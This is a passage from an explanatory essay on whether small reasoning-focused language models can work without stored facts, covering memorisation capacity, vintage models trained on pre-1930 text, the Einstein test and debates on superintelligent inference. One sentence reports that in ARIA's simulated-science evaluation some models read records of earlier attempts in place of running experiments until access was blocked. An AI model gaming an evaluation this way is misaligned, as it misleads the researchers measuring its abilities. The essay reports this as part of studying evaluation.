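Morris and colleagues later put the figure at about 3.6 bits, or 450 megabytes for the same model. But their figure covers everything a model memorises about its training text beyond what it could predict from general patterns, which includes more than factual knowledge.

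*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives an idea of how much storage a fact needs. An institution's founding year could be any of about 500 years, so storing it takes about nine bits. Two billion bits could therefore hold about 220 million founding years, if the model stored nothing else. But Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Since capacity grows in proportion to size, a billion-parameter core could hold roughly a thousandth of Wikidata.

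A model trained on ordinary text mostly retains the facts that the text repeats. Li found that, for things with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Texts about a famous bridge name it, but few mention the year it opened.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a limit which implies that, with memory fixed, a model that covers more independent facts should recall each one less accurately. This supports Karpathy's plan to leave out obscure facts, since a small model trained on everything may recall most of it imprecisely.

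It also helps to explain why looking things up works so well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at two bits per parameter it could store about one bit for every hundred tokens. Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection". Text in the model's input doesn't need to be compressed this way, which is why a model answers questions about a book much better when given the relevant chapter.

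### A small model that excels at mathematics

A model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo may be the closest thing so far to a cognitive core. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, which has three billion parameters, matched others hundreds of times larger on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It did worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

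| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not disclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each ability uses parameters. In their view, solving problems with checkable answers takes a small set of skills, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, that a model can reuse across problems. Each additional fact, however, needs its own space in the parameters.

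The model could have memorised some competition problems, although the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. They also tested it on eight programming contests held from late April through May 2026. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Extra thinking helped much more with mathematics than with science. In one test, the model attempted each problem 32 times, picked out five important claims from each attempt and checked them. An attempt with one failed claim counted about a third as much as one with none. This procedure halved the model's errors on the AIME, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but cut its errors on GPQA by only about a tenth, from 29.8% to 27.1%. If many of the science errors came from missing knowledge, that would explain the difference, because checking cannot supply facts the model lacks.

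But GPQA is a poor test of how little VibeThinker knows. Its questions require reasoning as well as facts, and a model that scores 70 on graduate-level science questions knows a fair amount of science. A closed-book test of obscure facts would measure its knowledge more directly. The table also shows that size cannot explain the whole gap. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker, yet it scored six points higher on GPQA and ten points lower on the AIME. Training must account for much of that difference.

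VibeThinker also had knowledge before Xu and colleagues trained it to reason, because they started from a pre-trained model. They taught it with worked solutions from larger models, then used reinforcement learning, giving the most weight to problems it solved about half the time. Their use of larger models fits Karpathy's prediction that large models would have to help make the small ones.

### Do knowledge and reasoning scores rise together?

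Bojie Li's study provides the missing kind of test, though not for VibeThinker. It asked models 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out, ranging from well known to very obscure. Li compared the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and did the same with scores that developers had published for other tests. For each test, Li fitted the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

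where "months" is the model's release date. The number c is the monthly improvement among models of the same size. The table also shows how much of the variation among models their size alone accounts for.

| Test | Models | Variation that size accounts for | Points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
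| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

A model released a year later at the same size would score about 24 points higher on GPQA but only about one point higher on Li's factual questions. Developers have found ways to get much more reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but hardly any more factual knowledge. The scores still rise together to some extent, because larger models tend to be better at both.

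Li's choice of questions exaggerates the link between knowledge and size. If a stronger reference model got a question wrong and a weaker one got it right, Li dropped the question as ambiguous. Some of those questions were probably fine, and removing them makes scores track model size more closely. SimpleQA shows the same pattern without that filter, but only ten models had published scores. The gains on GPQA may also come partly from developers training their models for that kind of test.

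Another of Li's results suggests that storing facts needn't make a model slow. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' factual scores, while the number used for each token accounted for 41%. A model can therefore store many facts in parameters it seldom uses, which weakens the practical case for removing those facts.

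### Moving facts elsewhere

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek went further with a design called Engram, which adds a large lookup table to the network. The network uses short sequences of words to find entries in the table, so it can retrieve common associations instead of reconstructing them through several layers of calculation. Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that used Engram with an ordinary model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored about three points higher on MMLU and five points higher on a set of varied reasoning problems.

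The larger gain in reasoning supports the idea that storing facts uses capacity that reasoning could use. But Engram doesn't produce a model that reasons well with little knowledge. The table is part of the model and is learned during training, and the model as a whole ends up with more factual knowledge.

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, instead tried to make an existing Qwen model with half a billion parameters forget 15 facts about which country a city is in. During training, they adjusted the model to stop a simple classifier from identifying the city from the model's internal activity. They also penalised the model for giving the right country from memory and rewarded it for finding the country in a supplied text. By the end, it named none of the countries from memory but all of them when it had the text.

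Peng and colleagues suggest that forgetting freed the model to reason, because it began to answer school mathematics problems in numbered steps. Their evidence is very weak. They show sample answers but no overall score, and the original model had already solved one of the sample problems. They also acknowledge that the numbered steps could be a side effect of the training. Forgetting 15 countries could not have freed much space either. Choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so the 15 facts amount to about 115 bits, in a model that could store around a billion.

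Merullo's edit to OLMo is better evidence that developers can remove knowledge and keep reasoning, although it also damaged the model's arithmetic.

### Filtering the training text

Developers can also keep a subject out of a model by removing it from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* as a way to make open models safer. They filtered out material related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. These models knew much less about that subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but did as well on unrelated tests. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not easily restore the knowledge. The models could still use such information when it appeared in their input.

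That last result is a problem for safety, but a cognitive core would need to do the same thing. The models applied general abilities to facts they had never stored. However, the experiment removed only one subject from their training, and they were trained normally on everything else.

Filtering a model's training text should work best on facts that the model can't derive from what else it knows, such as names and dates, and worst on skills that it can rebuild by reasoning. Hacking, for example, depends heavily on understanding how software works, which a model can learn from ordinary programming text. A model that reasons well and understands a program may be able to work out how somebody could misuse it, even if its training text never discussed attacks.

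### Looking things up in an unfamiliar world

Altman's tiny model would depend on finding the right information, and that is harder without background knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from *SynthWorlds*, with its matching documents about a real world and an invented one. Gu and colleagues defined the advantage of stored knowledge as

knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world

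Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely its words matched the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one, an advantage of about 20 points.

A single search before answering helped the models in both worlds, but it helped more in the familiar one, so that advantage grew slightly, by four points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The advantage shrank, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively, when the models alternated between searching and reasoning, so that they could use what they found to guide the next search.

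When Gu and colleagues gave the models the necessary documents, mixed with some irrelevant ones, the advantage disappeared. Models sometimes did even better in the invented world, perhaps because they had no memorized facts to distract them from the text. The models could therefore reason well about unfamiliar people and places, but had difficulty finding the documents.

Some of that difficulty may come from the search tool, which used a language model to index the documents and found fewer of the right ones in the invented world. A better tool might close the gap without changing the model that does the reasoning.

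A second task is harder to explain in that way. The models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, as in the Wikipedia game. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in the real world than in the other. Letting it read the pages reduced the difference by about nine points. Both worlds had the same links, but in the real one the model could use what it already knew. For example, one model looking for the page about the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page the model had visited mentioned Belgium.

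Chess masters have a similar advantage, since they know which moves are worth considering. A small model that runs very fast could make up for some of its missing knowledge by following many more links. But this evidence supports Karpathy's concession that a core needs a basic education, and counts against Altman's remark that it "doesn't matter whether the model has the knowledge". How much education it needs is still unclear, because Gu and colleagues hid only names and dates, leaving their models with concepts such as "city" and "university".

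Reasoning could help a small model make better use of the knowledge it has. *Thinking to Recall* found that a reasoning trace improved factual recall most in the less capable models, which seem to store more facts than they can readily produce.

### Does ordinary training tie reasoning to knowledge?

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that today's training can't produce a good reasoning core. A model trained to predict the next token can often predict correctly from which words tend to appear together, without learning the method that produced them. Its reasoning then works only on material that resembles the training text. For example, most programming languages number the items in a list from zero, and models told to number them from one often still start from zero.

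To test this, Han and colleagues gave models easy programming tasks in two obscure languages. One has only eight commands, and programs in the other run in several directions across a grid. The prompt explained each language's rules and included worked examples. In the eight-command language, GPT-4o printed a two-letter word correctly 13% of the time with ten examples, and it never succeeded in copying a short text or sorting a list. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, printed the word 65% of the time and copied the text 95% of the time, but sorted the list only 1% of the time.

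These models date from 2024, and o1's better results suggest that reinforcement learning after pre-training already makes reasoning less dependent on familiar material. The models may also have failed because they lacked procedural knowledge, rather than because they could not reason outside familiar material. Sorting a list with eight primitive commands is hard for human programmers too, and someone who has never used the language doesn't know the tricks that make it manageable.

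Han and colleagues propose training a reasoner with rewards from the start. It would see only a little text at a time and learn to read from and write to a separate memory that holds the facts. As evidence, they trained two programs to play Go on a small board. One imitated games by strong human players and then improved through rewards, while the other learned from rewards alone and became the better player. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which also learned from rewards alone, had earlier surpassed AlphaGo, which began with human games.

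Go is a favourable example, because its rules determine which moves are best and a program can discover them by playing. A program could not learn what causes a fever by playing against itself. Han and colleagues also accept that learning a natural language by trial and error is not feasible, since a model would have to choose among some 40,000 tokens at every step. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols and adding symbols gradually. The gains from abstract data in *Procedural Pretraining* offer some support for this approach, but those models still learned from ordinary text afterwards.

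VibeThinker's success in recent programming contests doesn't answer Han's objection. The contest problems were new, but the model solved them in Python, one of the most common languages in training text. Han's tasks were familiar problems in an unfamiliar language. A cognitive core would have to handle both kinds of novelty, because most subjects would be new to it.

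## Can an AI work out discoveries it was never told about?

Making a new scientific discovery is a harder test than using an unfamiliar programming language, because nobody has written the answer down yet. But today's models have learned from accounts of every famous discovery, so a model that explains why starlight bends near the Sun may only be recalling its training text.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries by restating them as puzzles without the technical terms, but a model may still recognise them. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can check whether a finding is new to a model if outsiders cannot search its training text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that when a model is told to ignore everything after a certain date, later knowledge still gets into its answers, especially knowledge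 only indirectly connected to the question.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested a cleaner test. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?*, reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI. A model that learns only from text written before a chosen date is called a vintage language model.

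In May 2026, five researchers proposed more detailed rules. Experts would choose a breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and the system would learn only from what people knew before that breakthrough. The testers would tell the system which problem to solve, but not which facts later turned out to matter. The system could request experiments, and the testers would supply the results of any that scientists could have done at the time. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

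The test is fairer if the system can run experiments. A system that can only read cannot collect data missing from its sources, just as Brahe could not have worked out the distance to a star by thought alone.

### What Einstein had to go on

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether and detected none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the motion. In 1905 Einstein assumed instead that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity. This theory, special relativity, conflicted with Newton's law of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the planets instantly, because in special relativity people moving at different velocities disagree about which distant events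 happen at the same instant.

There was little other evidence against Newton. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and that astronomers had blamed it on Vulcan. Einstein's main clue was something that Newton's theory got right but didn't explain. In that theory, a body's gravitational mass determines how hard gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. With g for the strength of gravity,

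acceleration of a falling body = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g

If the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass were different for gold and wood, they would fall at different rates. Experiments had shown that the ratio was the same for different materials to about one part in a billion. For Newton this was a coincidence.

In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and that anything they let go of would stay beside them. Conversely, if a physicist in a sealed box accelerating upwards through empty space released several objects together, they would all hit the floor together, whatever they were made of, because the floor would be rising to meet them. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, at least within a small region. This is the equivalence principle, and it explains why the two masses always match.

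The principle also makes predictions. If the box is 3 metres wide and accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, light takes a hundred-millionth of a second to cross it. In that time the floor gains on the light by

½ × 9.8 × (10^−8)² ≈ 5 × 10^−16 metres

To the physicist, the light seems to bend downwards by that amount, so gravity should bend light too. The distance is less than a third of the width of a proton, and no instrument could have detected the effect in a room, so Einstein could not have got the idea by looking for patterns in measurements.

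Einstein needed eight more years to finish the theory. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right equations, but abandoned them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. In November 1915, Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks. The third accounted for Mercury's orbit, and the fourth gave the final equations.

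A cutoff of 1911 makes Hassabis's test much easier than a cutoff of 1900 would. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the model could have learned it from its training text. It would mainly have to find the right mathematics, and Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do that if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions.

### A model that stops in 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. His prompts described physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In 1905 Einstein explained this effect by proposing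 that light carries its energy in separate packets.

According to Zhang, Hla's model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Hla also gave it a thought experiment about an accelerating box. The model failed in most cases, and Zhang says it usually imitated the wording of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it first seems. The model's phrase leaves out how much energy each packet has, which is the part of Einstein's theory that made it testable. Newton thought light consisted of particles, so text from before 1900 already contained a similar idea. Later physics may also have reached the model by another route. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Hla used answers written by modern language models to teach the chat version to follow instructions.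 The thought experiment was an even bigger hint, because thinking of the box was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

Hla has since trained a model of the same size on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, the training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not special relativity or the photon. This is close to the physics Einstein had at the start of 1905, so it is a better starting point for the test.

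### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Talkie, one of the largest vintage models, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on text from the web.

Talkie and its twin differ only in the text they learned from. The twin did better on questions of knowledge, but its lead shrank by about half when the researchers dropped the questions that were anachronistic for 1930. Talkie did about as well as its twin at understanding language and handling numbers. The change of text therefore affected the models' knowledge much more than these basic skills.

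Programming tests whether a vintage model can go beyond its training text, because there were no digital computers in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models of several sizes some examples in the programming language Python, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as a program that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

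The change is only one character, but it suggests the model had learned something general about reversing an operation. Books from before 1931 describe ciphers of this kind, so only the programming language was new. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, whose training text included code, but they improved slowly as they got larger.

### Why these failures prove little

Luo's group trained another vintage model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. They compared several vintage models with two modern ones on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%.

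| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A person who did that badly at school science would not discover relativity either, no matter what books they had, so the model's failure to do so is almost no evidence of what a stronger system could do with the same text.

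Part of the problem is a shortage of training text. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 700 times as many tokens as Hla's model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement but still far less capable than today's best.

Text quality matters too. Everything from before 1931 was on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

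The tests can also put vintage models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later facts leak into the training text. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The current version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to publications that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library records gave only the year each series started, so later issues got into the training text.

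Such leaks seem to be rare. By a lenient standard, Talkie could describe 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff on Luo's list. But it could describe only 53% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM only about 20%, so the test probably misses some leaked facts because the models recall so little. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become harder to prevent as the collections grow. A single leaked encyclopedia article about curved space could spoil a test on general relativity.

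Most vintage models are not meant for this kind of test. One of the newest, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), works in classical Chinese and is intended for research on historical language and on knowledge cutoffs.

### Experiments in invented worlds

Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by inventing the laws that a system has to discover. This also lets them test the strongest available models instead of small vintage ones. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, did this with a system called Albert. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five rules quite unlike those on Earth.

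In each world, a language model gets between three and six simulated instruments. It first takes some exploratory measurements. Then it proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, picks the most useful experiment, runs it, and starts again with the new result. It submits a theory within 24 hours. The table shows how many rules two models had found by June 2026.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
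|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Physics | 3 at most | 3 at most |
| Ecology | 3 at most | 3 at most |
| Genetics | 3 at most | 3 at most |

The models could not have recalled these rules, so they must have worked out any they found from experiments. In physics, ecology and genetics, no model found all the rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so newer models may well do better.

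The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. If a model has a 50% chance of finding each of five rules, independently, it will find 2.5 on average in a single run, but the best of three runs will average 3.4. ARIA also did not penalise false rules, so a theory could score well even if half its rules were false.

ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in the training text of future models, but this means that outsiders cannot judge how strange the rules are. A rule that swaps the roles of two familiar quantities would be much easier to find than one that needs a new concept. In early runs, some models looked through the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

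### Good predictions without the law

A system can also learn to predict the world accurately without finding the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, demonstrated this with a transformer that learned to predict planets' positions from simulated orbits. It became accurate even for solar systems it had not seen before. Kepler had reached a similar stage in the seventeenth century, when he could predict orbits from their geometric shapes. Newton then explained the orbits by a force:

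force = G × mass of the sun × mass of the planet ÷ distance²

where G is a constant. To find out whether their model had learned anything equivalent, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet, and then asked it for the force at other points. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples. This one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems they tried.

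They found something similar with models that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. These models tended to treat two positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. Knowing which moves are allowed is enough to predict a legal move, which is all the training had rewarded.

Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, told *Nature* that AI models cannot yet work out universal laws from sparse data. His study supports a narrower conclusion. The orbit model was a specialised network that had received only positions, while Newton could also use falling objects, the tides and the Moon. Its task also did not require a simple law, because a collection of shortcuts predicted the orbits just as well. ARIA's models had to state the rules explicitly, and they could design experiments to tell rival rules apart.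 This probably explains much of the difference in results.

### Can language models "jump"?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, cites the orbital study to support the broader claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of discoveries like Einstein's. In a letter to a friend, Einstein described discovery as jumping from experience to a theory's basic assumptions, then deducing what they imply. Zahavy identifies this jump with abduction, which means inventing a new explanation.

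Zahavy argues by elimination that Einstein reached general relativity through abduction. Induction could not have produced the theory, because Newton's law already fitted nearly all the data. A system looking for the most compact description of the observations would probably have added a planet like Vulcan instead of revising its account of space and time. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because the necessary premises were missing. Zahavy thinks Einstein managed the abduction by imagining the physical sensation of falling, which he believes a system that has only processed words cannot do. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems a realistic simulated world in which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

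ARIA's results are hard to reconcile with the general form of the claim. GPT-5.5 has no body, and nobody had published the rules of the chemistry world, yet it proposed hypotheses that explained its observations, and five of them were right. Zahavy could answer that GPT-5.5 could take unlimited measurements, so it could rely on induction where Einstein could not, and that Albert is a simple version of the interactive world he recommends. But Albert's instruments gave the models readings, without the sensations that Zahavy considers essential. He also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with only a few examples each, requires an abductive leap, and language models have become good at these puzzles.

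Another experiment tests a smaller part of the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave 14 models 259 problems in which the usual answer breaks one of the stated conditions and only one other answer fits. Several models dropped the usual answer and found the right one, which shows that they are not bound to repeat the most familiar answer. But Einstein had no list of conditions that ruled out Newton's physics, and no guarantee that a single correct answer existed.

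Other critics doubt that abduction requires a body even in people. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who was trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics implied that they should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

E = h × frequency

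where h is a constant. At high frequencies each unit is so large that heat can rarely supply one, and the infinity disappears. Balani and Panda simplify the history, since Planck was also fitting new measurements and physicists recognised the full problem with the classical theory only later. But he was certainly working with equations and not with imagined sensations.

Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, treated gravity as the effect of a particle, and derived the equations mostly by deduction. So even general relativity did not strictly need the thought experiment of the falling man, although Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) adds that one documented case of abduction without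 physical interaction is enough to refute the claim that it is impossible. It acknowledges that a single case would not show how often or how reliably a system could do it.

Balani and Panda still think that language models can't perform abduction, but for a different reason. They argue that a system abandons a rule only if being wrong carries a physical penalty, and that a model with fixed parameters faces no such penalty. This argument is less convincing than their example. Planck cared about the contradiction even though the falsity of classical physics did not make his brain use noticeably more energy. Developers can make a system pursue contradictions too, by rewarding it for resolving them.

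Luciano Floridi and colleagues, whom Balani and Panda also discuss, raise the more troublesome objection that scientific text is full of finished explanations, so a model can recombine old ones into something that looks like a new hypothesis. Hla's "independent pulses" may well be an example. ARIA's chemistry rules are harder to explain this way, because the hypotheses also had to fit experiments in a world that no text describes. Mathematics also provides evidence against the objection. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called an AI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

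Zahavy is more persuasive about what made Einstein start. Newton's theory worked very well, and nobody had asked for a replacement. By contrast, Hla described the puzzling observations to his model, ARIA's models were told that there were rules to find, and even the formal Einstein Test specifies the problem to solve. Zahavy grants that a model searching the literature for contradictions might find that a constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. A stricter test would give a system everything people knew in 1906, without a question, and check whether it started working on gravity.

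## How much could a superintelligence infer from little evidence?

Einstein had little evidence when he began work on gravity. He knew that inertial and gravitational mass always matched, that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law, and that Newton's law conflicted with special relativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks that even Einstein made poor use of his evidence. If so, a far better reasoner might learn a great deal about the world from a few moments of video.

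### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test, during a solar eclipse, whether starlight bends near the Sun as general relativity predicts. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if it didn't. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky quotes Einstein's answer, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord", and argues that it was less arrogant than it sounds.

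Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. Somebody who starts with 100 million possible theories needs about 27 bits to single one out, because halving 100 million 27 times leaves less than one. With only 20 bits, about 100 theories would remain, and the evidence would not favour the true one. Because Einstein wrote down the right equations, Yudkowsky concludes that he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out. Having exactly enough would be an odd coincidence, so he probably had plenty to spare and could be confident before the eclipse.

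The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who feel sure of their theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been lucky. If 1,000 physicists each have enough evidence to narrow the possibilities to 1,000 theories, and each picks one at random, on average one physicist will be right. Historians will remember him, although he had no better grounds for confidence than the others. Le Verrier was just as sure of the planet Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein had already been right about special relativity, which suggests more than luck, but his success alone can't show how much evidence he had.

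### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines people making better use of evidence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in what looks like a binary code. The signals stop after seven weeks, when there have been 4,194,304. People notice that the code nearly repeats every 16,384 signals, as it would if each stretch were one row of a picture. They eventually work out that the picture probably shows objects in a space with five dimensions. A new picture then arrives every ten years. By the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

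The humans in the story, who stand for an AI, conclude that they live in a simulation on the aliens' computer, where a decade of human thought takes almost no time for the aliens. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory, and that it might guess the theory from a single frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

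The third frame is needed to show a change in speed, because two frames can show only speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 0.5 centimetres by the second frame and 2.2 by the third, so it is speeding up. Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame, because some constant acceleration fits any three evenly timed positions.

Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from data. A reasoner can't expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything the people in his story achieve. His standard is Solomonoff's method, which would weigh every computable universe that could have produced the signals. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that not even a superintelligence will come close to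 that standard.

### Many theories fit the same frames

titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply grants that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, the markings near its middle shift further than those near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. A solid object would look like that in a flat picture, so the system could infer that space has three dimensions. After that, each new frame adds less.

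The larger problem is that the video contains almost no trace of the law of gravity. According to Newton, all masses attract one another, yet two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and don't visibly move together. Suppose they weigh 0.1 kilograms each and are half a metre apart. With G as the gravitational constant, the force between them is

G × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

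In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on it, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the system would have to assume an unseen object some 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. A simpler explanation would be that things accelerate downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

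The spaceship gives Yudkowsky some support, because it is Einstein's accelerating box again. A system that noticed it could not tell gravity from a moving camera would have thought of something close to the equivalence principle. But thinking of a theory is different from having evidence for it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of Einstein against Newton afterwards = odds before × [P(frames | Einstein) ÷ P(frames | Newton)]

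Near the Earth's surface, the two theories disagree by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of two centimetres, that difference is less than the width of an atom. Both theories therefore give the frames almost the same probability, so the fraction in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the odds barely change. However clever the system is, it can't use the frames to choose between the theories.

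Even the fall might be misleading. The reply includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study. Near the end, titotal reveals that both came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

One answer to these objections is that general relativity might be likely even before any evidence comes in. Newton's law looks simpler to people who learned it at school, but Einstein's central equation is also short, and a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces might find it just as natural. That is plausible for somebody who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but three frames of an apple would not supply that knowledge.

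Another answer is that a real photograph contains much more than a falling apple. It has shadows and reflections, and it exists only because somebody built a camera. A reasoner with unlimited computing power might ask which laws of physics allow both apples and camera-makers to exist. Solomonoff's method would do roughly this, but no real computer could simulate all the universes it would have to consider.

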